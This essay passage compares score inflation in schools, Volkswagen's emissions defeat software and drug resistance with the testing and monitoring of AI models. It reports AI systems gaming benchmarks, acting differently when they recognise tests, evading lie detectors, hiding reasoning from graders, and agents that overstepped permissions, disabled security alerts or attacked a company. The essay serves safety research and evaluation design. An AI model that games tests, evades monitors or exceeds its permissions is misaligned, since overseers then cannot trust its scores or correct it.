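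*Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that there is little evidence that high stakes inflate scores, and that much of it comes from this one study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests. It attributes the inflation to lax test security instead. (Lake Wobegon, a fictional town where all the children are above average, gave its name to a 1988 finding that almost every American state reported above-average scores.) The complaint about anonymity is fair, because nobody else can check the data. The researchers had promised anonymity to get any district to take part, and one district withdrew weeks before the testing because it feared being identified. Lax security is a less convincing explanation of this study's results, because the pupils did equally well on a second version of the test that the researchers gave them.

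### State scores and the national test

Other researchers have compared states' own tests with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils take. Schools face no consequences for the results. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the test can cover far more of a subject than one exam paper.

In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded and penalised schools based on a state test called KIRIS, which was meant to measure much the same skills as NAEP. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test and slipped slightly on NAEP. Kentucky's teachers seem to have understood why, since in a survey they credited their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional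 Results Information System (KIRIS)*).

Texas had gains on its state test so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared these gains with those on NAEP using effect sizes, meaning the change in average score divided by the standard deviation. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading on NAEP improved by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On the state test, the gains for different groups ranged from 0.31 to 0.49.

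The state test also showed black and Hispanic pupils catching up with white pupils in reading, but NAEP did not. Low-scoring schools are under the most pressure to raise scores and often have many black and Hispanic pupils. If teachers in those schools spend more time on test preparation, the gap in state test scores can narrow without any change in the gap in reading ability.

But some of the Texan gains were real. In fourth-grade mathematics, NAEP scores rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than in the country overall. Gains on the state test were even larger, though they covered slightly different years. In Klein and colleagues' other two comparisons, fourth-grade reading and eighth-grade mathematics, Texas did not improve much more than the rest of the country.

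Different scores on two tests don't prove that either test is wrong, since no two tests cover exactly the same material. Pupils may try less hard on NAEP, but this should affect every year about equally, so it shouldn't hide an improvement. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable score inflation in several states, including some with quite different testing systems, so the quirks of one state's test probably don't fully explain it.

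### Cheating in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for cheating by teachers or administrators, such as changing answers after the test, which is more serious than narrow teaching. They searched every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 of Chicago's public schools gave on a standardised test between 1993 and 2000.

One sign was a large gain that did not last, since pupils don't learn anything when a teacher corrects their answer sheets. For each class, Jacob and Levitt ranked the average gain from 0 (the smallest) to 1 (the largest) and calculated:

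fluctuation score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of the same pupils' gain next year)²

A class at the 50th percentile in both years scores 0.5. If a class is at the 95th percentile one year and its pupils are at the 5th the next, it scores about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2.

The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils in a class giving the same answers to a run of consecutive questions, or missing easy questions and getting hard ones right. Neither sign proves cheating, because a good teacher can produce large gains and a class that has spent months on fractions may answer alike. But Jacob and Levitt expected the two signs to be almost unrelated in honest classes. If they were completely unrelated, 0.25% of classes would be in the top 5% on both, but for each subject test, 1.1% were. From excesses like this, they estimated that serious cheating happened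 in at least 4 to 5% of classes each year.

The true figure was probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt simulated a teacher who changed three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, their method caught only 4% of cases. If the teacher changed six answers for half the class, it caught a little over half, or 34% if the changes were spread at random. The false positive rate was only 2% for a good teacher who achieved the same gain honestly, but the true positive rate depended heavily on how much teachers cheated and how carefully they hid it.

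In 2002, the Chicago schools let the researchers check the method. A few weeks after the usual exam, more than 100 classes took another test under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows average gains in reading since the previous year.

| Group of classes | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers without a large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
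| Large gain without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Classes chosen for their large gains should do somewhat worse on a retest because of the winner's curse. But the third group also had large gains and kept its full gain in reading, so chance cannot explain why the first group lost more than half of its gain.

Cheating also increased when the stakes rose. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. In classes one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the likelihood of cheating by 0.43 percentage points and the other raised it by about 0.65. Together, these increases roughly equal the average cheating rate of 1.1%. Classes well above average, which faced little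 risk from either policy, showed no significant change.

### Four reasons for a higher score

A rising score can reflect real learning, coaching, reallocation or fraud. Coaching means teaching pupils things that help only with this kind of test, such as how to eliminate wrong answers in a multiple-choice question. Reallocation means moving teaching time from material the test leaves out to material it covers.

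A test samples only part of a subject, and its score is supposed to indicate how well pupils know the rest. If teachers neglect the rest, it no longer does, even if every question is a good one. People often defend reallocation by saying that the tested material is important, so pupils benefit when teachers concentrate on it. Koretz calls this defence "nonsense" in a passage from his book that Education Week (2008) quotes.

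Suppose a test covers the same 40 of a subject's 100 topics each year, and pupils know half of the tested topics and half of the others. Their teachers then concentrate on the 40, until pupils know 80% of the tested topics and 35% of the others. The score rises from 50% to 80%, but pupils' knowledge of the whole subject rises only from 50% to 53%, since 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 35 = 53. Nine tenths of the apparent improvement is therefore inflation, even though no one has cheated.

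Koretz also points out in Education Week (2008) that teachers can inflate scores only if they can predict something about this year's test, which they usually can. Texas released the questions after each exam and wrote new ones for the next, but the format and content stayed very similar.

Researchers can partly separate the four causes by testing the same pupils again:

| Cause of the higher score | New questions of the same design, with good security | A different test of the same subject |
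|---|---|---|
| Real learning | Gain remains | Gain mostly remains |
| Reallocated teaching | Gain remains | Gain shrinks if the test covers neglected topics |
| Coaching to the format | Gain remains | Gain shrinks if the format differs |
| Fraud | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |

The suspected cheats in Chicago lost much of their gain even though the retest was similar to the original. The pupils that Koretz and colleagues studied did equally well on a parallel form but worse on other tests, which suggests reallocation or coaching. Reallocation and coaching are harder to tell apart. The researchers' own test kept the content and changed only the types of question, so the seven-month gap in mathematics looks at least partly like coaching. But a teacher who has seen a topic only in multiple-choice questions may also have taught it more narrowly.

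### Evidence that accountability raised real learning

In 2001, Congress passed the No Child Left Behind Act, which required every state to test its pupils annually and act on the results. Some states already did this. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) estimated the law's effect by comparing how scores departed from their earlier trends in those states and in the states where accountability was new. If accountability works, scores should have improved more in the second group.

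In their 2009 working paper, Dee and Jacob measured achievement with NAEP, a test schools had no reason to prepare pupils for. They found that by 2007 the law had raised average fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They also found some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, particularly among low-achieving pupils, but no evidence of improvement in reading.

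The mathematics gain is hard to dismiss as score inflation. Teachers apparently taught more mathematics, or taught it better, as the multitask model allows when a reward increases total effort. They may also have taken the time from subjects the law ignored, such as history or art, and a mathematics test can't show whether they did. This finding and the earlier ones can both be right. In Texas, too, fourth-graders did improve in mathematics, but the state test exaggerated the improvement.

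### Cars that recognised their emissions test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests. In these laboratory tests, the cars ran on rollers and followed a fixed schedule of speeds. The software detected a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emissions controls fully on during tests, so the cars passed. On the road, it reduced the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

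Unlike the other products that passed a test, Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when they were being tested. The CAST drugs really did suppress extra heartbeats in the patients who went on to the main part of the trial. More laboratory tests of the cars would have given the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover the problem by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

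The engineers, not the car, had the motive to deceive, and they wrote the car's response to the test into its software. Someone examining a single car could have found that its laboratory results were a bad guide to its emissions on the road without knowing who wanted it to pass or why.

### Benchmarks and AI developers

In AI development, the closest equivalent to a teacher is the developer, who faces the consequences of the model's test results. A high score attracts customers and investors, much as a school gains from its pupils' results. Developers can train a model on many problems like those in a benchmark, which resembles reallocation, or train it to produce answers in the form the benchmark expects, which resembles coaching. If the benchmark's own questions get into the training data, even by accident, the result is the same as when a teacher hands out the answers.

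OpenAI audited leading coding benchmarks in 2026 and found that their scores had lost much of their meaning. It found that the most advanced models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified during training. The solutions are public, so developers can easily include them in training data by accident. Remembering a solution involves no attempt to mislead, but the model's score then overstates how well it would do on new problems, as students' scores did in Texarkana.

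Models can also cheat during the test. Software engineers have long known that a repair tool may find a patch that passes the tests without fixing the program. A language model can also read the tests, work out what they check, and write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring. METR did not consider these figures robust, and long horizons are hard to measure anyway because few test tasks take people that long.

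Undetected cheating is a bigger problem for METR than detected cheating, because an evaluator who knows which attempts were dishonest can report the score with and without them. Even Jacob and Levitt's carefully designed method for detecting cheating in Chicago schools missed most of the moderate cheating in their simulations, and the classes with the most carefully hidden changes were the hardest to find. Developers' monitoring may likewise miss a capable model's less obvious shortcuts, which would leave the corrected score too high.

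### Models that recognise tests of their behaviour

Whether a model detects that it is being tested may matter more for misalignment tests, which are meant to measure what it tends to do, than for benchmarks, which usually measure what it can do. Pupils who know they are taking a mathematics exam still have to solve the problems, but a model that detects an honesty test may be able to pass by behaving honestly only until the test ends.

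Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. This shows that it can grow about tenfold during training, but a single run doesn't establish how common such increases are.

The same research gives some evidence that awareness affects behaviour. After Apollo and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, the models took far fewer of them in tests. But their chains of thought often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen this awareness, and more common when they weakened it. Part of the improvement therefore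 probably came from recognising the tests, although the training may also have reduced covert actions in general.

A model that gets better at recognising tests can look better aligned. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of its tests, the developer sees misbehaviour in 4.9% of them. If it recognises 20.6%, the developer sees misbehaviour in 4.0%. The measured rate has fallen by almost a fifth, but the model behaves no better with its users.

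The real effect could be larger, because researchers often measure awareness by what a model writes in its chain of thought, and a model might recognise a test without writing that down. It could also be smaller, because a model may write that a situation looks artificial without acting on it. Results would be most misleading if a model recognised exactly those tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, since even a low overall rate of awareness could then hide most of the misbehaviour. Tests for serious misbehaviour may be especially easy to recognise, because they often rely on dramatic situations that ordinary users rarely create.

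### Where the comparison with teachers holds

Before anyone tests their pupils, teachers already want to keep their jobs, and most also want their pupils to learn. A bonus changes what they are paid for without necessarily changing what they care about. In the example with ten teaching hours, removing the bonus sets w back to zero, and the teacher goes back to spending five hours on each part.

A model's dispositions, the counterpart of a teacher's values, come from training, so the reward can change them. If a developer rewards a model for passing tests and then stops, the model keeps whatever habits the updates produced. It has no earlier values to return to, as a teacher who wanted to teach well would. The multitask model therefore poorly describes what happens inside an AI model during training, though it describes the developer's choices quite well.

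It also means that a model can game a test without intending to. Suppose that during training it gets high rewards for behaving carefully in situations that look like tests, and nobody checks its behaviour as closely elsewhere. It may learn to be careful only where it finds the usual signs of a test. This is more like Volkswagen's software than a teacher's deceit, except that no engineer wrote the rule. The developer would get the same misleading result whether or not the model had a hidden aim.

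When a model recognises a test and reasons about what the testers want, it is much more like Campbell's teachers than like a bacterium. Resistance takes several rounds of treatment to spread, and even the models that Cundy and Gleave trained needed feedback on many answers before they learned to evade the lie detector. A model that works out a test's purpose from its text could give the testers what they want the first time. A completely new test would then protect a developer less than switching to a second chlamydia test protected doctors, because the new strain could not anticipate the second test.

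This requires the model to have some reason to behave differently when tested. Evidence that models detect tests doesn't by itself show that they have such a reason. A model might detect a test and behave as usual, as an honest teacher does when an inspector visits.

Jacob and Levitt found that cheating in Chicago schools rose mainly in the classes with the most to lose, as one would expect if teachers were weighing the consequences. A similar comparison could help researchers tell deliberate gaming from a learned habit in models. They could vary what a model believes will happen if it fails, such as whether the developer will retrain it, while keeping the other signs of a test the same. If the model behaves better only when failure would have consequences for it, that would point to a motive like the teachers'. If the consequences make no difference, a habit is more likely, although the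 model might also not believe what the researchers tell it.

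## Which remedies from these fields carry over to AI

Doctors, farmers, software engineers and education officials still rely on imperfect screens, but they have found ways to make evasion rarer or to notice it sooner. Each remedy works only under certain conditions, and AI developers can meet some of those conditions better than others.

### Two drugs or two toxins at once

Doctors treat tuberculosis with several antibiotics at the same time, which is called combination therapy. *Five rules for resistance management in the antibiotic apocalypse* (Raymond, 2019) illustrates why this works. If one bacterium in a million has a mutation that protects it from rifampicin, and one in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from a second drug, only about one in 100 trillion has both, provided the drugs act independently.

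An infection of ten billion bacteria would contain about 10,000 that could survive rifampicin and about 100 that could survive the other drug. The chance that at least one could survive both would be about 1 in 10,000.

The drugs have to be new to the infection and be given together. If a doctor gives rifampicin alone and adds the other drug only when rifampicin fails, the resistant bacteria may already have regrown to ten billion, and about 100 of those will resist the other drug too. Raymond reports that earlier treatment with a single drug is a major reason why combinations fail against tuberculosis. Resistance to a single drug can develop very predictably. *Towards evolutionary predictions* (Wortel, Agashe and colleagues, 2022) describes 20 HIV patients who took only the drug 3TC. In 19 of them, the same mutation took over the virus population within three months.

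Against other bacteria, drug combinations seem to help much less than the multiplication suggests. Raymond cites a review of 171 clinical trials in which combinations cut the share of infections that developed resistance from 5.6% to 3.1%. One likely reason is that bacteria can acquire resistance genes from each other, sometimes several at once.

Crop companies apply the same idea when they put two Bt toxins in one plant. Tabashnik's *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* contrasts Australia with the United States. Australian farmers grew single-toxin cotton with a 70% refuge until 2003, then switched completely to two-toxin cotton while their main pests were susceptible to both toxins. The pests remained susceptible more than ten years later. In the United States, the required refuge was as small as 4%, and one major pest had become resistant to the older toxin before two-toxin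 cotton arrived. Farmers also grew both kinds of cotton for eight years, so the insects could adapt to one toxin at a time. That pest is now resistant to both. The two countries have different pests, which may explain part of the difference in results.

Misalignment detectors are far less reliable than these drugs. A detector that catches 95% of lies misses one in 20, not one in a million. Two such detectors with independent errors would together miss one in 400. In the lie-detector experiments, that would have left about 160 undetected lies in the training data instead of about 3,000, which would probably have made it harder for the reward model to learn what those lies had in common.

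How the developer combines the detectors' results also matters. A bacterium that resists only one of two drugs usually still dies, so partial resistance gains it little. But if each detector takes one point off a model's reward, an answer that evades one of them earns an extra point, and training can build on that until the model evades both. The developer can remove this intermediate step by giving the same penalty whether one detector or both flag an answer. This produces more false positives, since two independent detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of honest answers would together flag almost 10%.

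### Weaknesses in common

The multiplication fails if one change defeats both screens. Biologists call this cross-resistance. Raymond discusses a trial in intensive care units that compared two approaches, giving different antibiotics to different patients and periodically switching the preferred antibiotic. Neither reduced resistance much. All three treatments used beta-lactams, the family that includes penicillin, and some enzymes can break down several drugs in this family. Also, 28% of patients already carried resistant bacteria at the start. More successful trials used six treatments and included drugs that bacteria need different genes to resist.

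Software engineers similarly hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. On a million test inputs, six versions never failed and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the failures were independent. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same unusual inputs.

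Combining misalignment detectors could help much less if they share a blind spot. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of misaligned models. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.1%. Now suppose 5% of misaligned models share a trait that hides them from every detector. Each detector still misses 10% overall, but together they miss slightly over 5%, and a fourth detector with the same blind spot would hardly help.

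Developers need detectors that fail for different reasons, and using different teams doesn't guarantee this. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) draws on immunology and cybersecurity to recommend "strategic diversity", which means combining tests of a model's behavior with tests of its internal activations, and using different methods to align a model and to check it. The immune system similarly relies on many types of cell, and companies hire outsiders to audit their computer security.

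The recommendation seems sensible, but activations and behaviour can both mislead in the same unfamiliar situations. The comparison with the immune system shows a harder problem. The body removes immune cells that react too strongly to its own tissue, much as a developer might adjust detectors that produce too many false positives. The body can test these cells on plenty of its own tissue, but developers have no collection of advanced models that they know to be aligned.

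OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes combining three kinds of evidence: fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. These cover different situations, but OpenAI acknowledges that a model may recognise a fixed test and may also recognise a simulation based on real conversations, because the simulated responses may be inconsistent. Evaluation awareness could therefore act like cross-resistance, in which one trait protects against several treatments. Developers can look for shared weaknesses by checking whether the methods miss the same cases.

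### High doses and refuges

The dose of a Bt toxin can determine whether an insect with only one resistant copy of a gene survives. If one copy in 1,000 is resistant and ten million insects feed on the crop, a low dose that kills only insects with no resistant copy leaves about 20,000 survivors, while a dose high enough to also kill insects with one resistant copy leaves about ten.

If half a million susceptible insects grow up in a refuge of ordinary crops, almost all of the ten resistant survivors will mate with one of these instead of each other, and the high dose of toxin in the Bt crop will kill the offspring that feed on it.

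Tabashnik reports that in India, where refuges were scarce, the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, became resistant to two toxins in less than ten years. In China, resistance rose while refuges were scarce and fell when they became more common. In the United States, the pest never became resistant. Farmers there relied on refuges for the first ten years, and then the pest-control programme in Arizona released 11.4 billion sterile moths between 2006 and 2014. A resistant moth that mates with a sterile one has no offspring. The government declared the pest eradicated in 2018.

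Accurate lie detectors resemble a high dose of an antibiotic, and weak ones may resemble a low dose. Raymond explains that many more mutations protect bacteria against a low dose than against a high one, and some of these lead to stronger resistance. A model might likewise learn to evade a weak detector slightly and then get better at evading it.

But developers can't just lower a detector's cut-off, the equivalent of increasing the dose, because that flags more honest answers too. A detector's true positive rate also depends on the kind of lies the model tells, which training changes. A detector that catches 95% of a model's lies at the start may catch a much smaller share after 1,000 updates. To notice the drop, the developer has to measure the rate again on the model's current answers, which requires another way to identify lies.

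The refuge works through mating, so it has no clear counterpart in AI. Nothing in ordinary training combines an evasive model with a non-evasive one to produce offspring that the detector catches. A KL penalty is the nearest equivalent, but it also holds back useful changes. Developers could instead leave the detector out of part of the training. This would weaken the pressure to make lies undetectable, but it would also reward lies that the detector would have caught. Farmers accept some crop damage in a refuge because it keeps the toxin working elsewhere, but a developer who wants an honest model would probably not accept rewarding some lies to keep the detector working.

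### Tests that nobody prepares for

A test gives more trustworthy results if nobody has used it to prepare. Education researchers call this kind of test an audit test. American states can compare their results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, but most pupils never take it, so it can't show which schools have inflated scores. In 2010, Daniel Koretz and Anton Béguin proposed building the audit into the ordinary exam. Some questions would cover the same knowledge but avoid the patterns that teachers had learned to expect. If a school's score rose by 20 points on the ordinary questions and five on the audit questions, most of the gain would probably be inflation. Officials would have to keep changing the audit questions, because teachers could learn to prepare for them too.

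In confirmatory drug trials, researchers similarly decide in advance what they will measure and recruit patients who took no part in the earlier trials. Shrinkage can estimate how much of an early result was luck, but new patients provide a result that the earlier luck did not affect. American regulators have traditionally wanted two successful trials. A useless drug with a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly beneficial in one trial has a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both.

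AI developers can keep tests out of training in the same way. This is hard because a developer who sees a bad result will want to fix the problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a company decides on release. For example, Zvi's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further. The tests worked as a filter, but if a later version passes them, the result will be less informative because the earlier failure influenced how OpenAI trained it.

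Suppose a misaligned model has a 5% chance of passing a held-out test. If a developer keeps making changes that don't fix the misalignment, and each new version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one version passes is 40% after ten versions and 64% after 20. It could be higher if the developer uses the test results to decide what to change.

Experience with image classifiers is more encouraging. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made new versions of two image tests that researchers had reused for years. On the new version of ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in almost the same order. Recht's team concluded that the new images were slightly harder and found little evidence that repeated use of the old tests had caused the drop. Developers of language models can keep a held-out test useful for longer by using it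 rarely, checking only whether the model passed, and replacing the questions.

Even a new test can be misleading if the model recognises it as one. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions by the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests, and part of that fall may be due to the model recognising the tests. Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. In a later study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though the rates were wrong.

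### Hiding the chain of thought from the grader

Developers can hold back a source of information, such as a model's chain of thought, as well as a set of questions. If the automated grader that sets the model's reward reads the chain of thought, training may teach the model to stop writing down its bad intentions without changing what it does.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing to train an advanced model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see the chain of thought. That way, monitors can still read it for signs of misbehaviour.

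Both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had access to the chain of thought during part of the training of several OpenAI models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the transcripts. At Anthropic, a technical error that went unnoticed for a long time exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function in the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists earlier errors.

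OpenAI found no clear sign that its models' reasoning had become less informative, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Its graders gave similar scores with and without the chain of thought, and a general measure of how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant. The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis but described how both checks could miss real damage. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected transcripts, and the grader lowered the reward only in those. That would be about 1.5 transcripts in 100,000 (the review mistakenly gives a figure ten times as high). Advanced models train on so many transcripts that even this might be enough to teach a model to stop mentioning such goals. The reviewer thought it unlikely that the training had made these models hide something concerning, and put the chance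 at perhaps 3%.

Hiding the chain of thought from graders only partly protects it. Rewarding certain final answers can still change the reasoning that leads to them, and a model trained on an earlier model's writing may copy that model's habits. But the precaution takes little effort compared with creating a new detector, and automatic checks of the training system can show whether developers have followed it.

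Outside evaluators could do some of this checking. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers should be able to show that training did not reward a model for working against them. Testing the finished model can't establish this, so evaluators need to see how the developer trained it. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo and three other organisations examine some of its internal material, including training data and checkpoints. Zvi welcomes this in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

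### Planted faults

Programmers can check how good their tests are by adding faults on purpose. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program and puts one small fault in each, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". If the tests catch 80 of 100 faulty copies, programmers can study the other 20 to see what the tests miss, though some of those may work exactly like the original.

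Planted faults can also help estimate how many natural ones remain:

estimated natural faults = natural faults found ÷ share of planted faults found

Suppose testers find 30 of 40 planted faults, or 75%, along with 15 natural ones. If natural faults are as likely to be found as planted ones, there are about 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20 natural faults in total, so about five remain. If they are only half as likely to be found, the estimate rises to 40, with 25 remaining.

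In ordinary software, planted faults resemble real ones fairly well. In 2014, René Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults from five open-source programs. For 73% of them, tests that caught the real fault also tended to catch simple planted ones. About 17% had no such match, often because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, which a small one-line change doesn't imitate.

Anthropic researchers tried the AI equivalent in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They wanted a model that would secretly aim for high scores from the reward model used to train it, even when this made its answers worse for users. They trained a model on invented documents about the supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases it had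 seen only in the documents. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with it, without knowing what the researchers had done. Three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its weights and training data.

This was a useful test of the auditors, and it showed how much access matters. But searching the training data helped the teams find the objective, because it contained documents that described the biases. If an objective arose by accident, the training data would probably not contain such documents. Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent, which found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the results of many attempts.

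*AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, gives more direct evidence that detection depends on how researchers plant a fault. Auditors identified behaviours more easily when models had learned them from invented documents than from examples. Training the models further to hide their behaviour made identification harder. So developers can't use a detector's success rate on planted faults as even an approximate estimate of its true positive rate on natural ones unless they know which kind of planting produces the most realistic faults.

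Auditors have also found faults that nobody planted. OpenAI reports that its auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Developers could test whether planted versions of these behaviours are as easy to find as the natural ones. This test would cover only natural faults already found, which may be easier to find than the rest.

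### Watching after release

Drug companies and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after a drug is approved, because trials are too small to reveal rare ones. Suppose a side effect harms one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives the drug to 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Once 500,000 people have taken the drug, there will be about 50 cases.

Most of these cases will go unreported. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir covered 37 studies and found that, in the median study, 94% of side effects never reached the reporting system. At that rate, the 50 cases would produce three reports. Regulators also usually don't know exactly how many people have taken a drug. One way around this is to compare shares of reports:

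reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention the problem ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

If 3% of a drug's reports mention liver failure, compared with 1% for other drugs, the ratio is 3. That doesn't prove the drug is responsible, but it gives regulators a reason to investigate. In resistance surveillance, by contrast, laboratories test samples from patients without waiting for anyone to suspect a problem. In both cases, the information is useful because people can act on it, as Sweden's laboratories did when they changed their chlamydia tests.

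AI companies have begun to build similar systems. OpenAI publishes some cases of misalignment from its own use, including one in which an agent told not to send Slack messages also disabled security alerts. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include some cases in which a model, outside of testing, deceives its developer to escape control.

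In some ways, AI developers are better placed than drug companies. They can keep records of what their models do, and they can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on their own computers, though they can't recall one whose weights they have published. But a patient with liver failure will eventually feel ill, whereas a user may never notice that a model has misled them. Reis and La Cava recommend continuing to test for misalignment after release, which they compare to "zero trust" in cybersecurity, where a system keeps checking users after they log in. Automatic monitors can help, although OpenAI acknowledges that they may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear.

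Drug monitoring protects patients by learning from harm to others. This works poorly if the first serious failure is irreversible, for example if a model escapes its developer's control and nobody can shut it down. The developer would learn that its detectors had failed only when it was too late to improve them. A clean record beforehand would offer little reassurance. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an unknown failure rate, a system that has run for a year without failure has only a 50% chance of running another year without one. A rare side effect appears in a few people at a time because patients' bodies differ, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so the same situation could cause many copies to misbehave at once.

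Monitoring has to stop a failure in progress, not just record it. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend live monitoring that can automatically pause an affected training run. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that isolating a model from the outside world is not enough by itself (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The company now monitors its most advanced models in most settings and combines several layers of protection, which help only to the extent that they don't share a weakness.

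Developers can also learn from minor incidents and failed attempts, as airlines learn from near misses. This would work well if serious misbehaviour usually developed from milder forms that monitors can catch. It would not work for a model that behaved well until misbehaviour had a good chance of succeeding, because that model might never produce a near miss.
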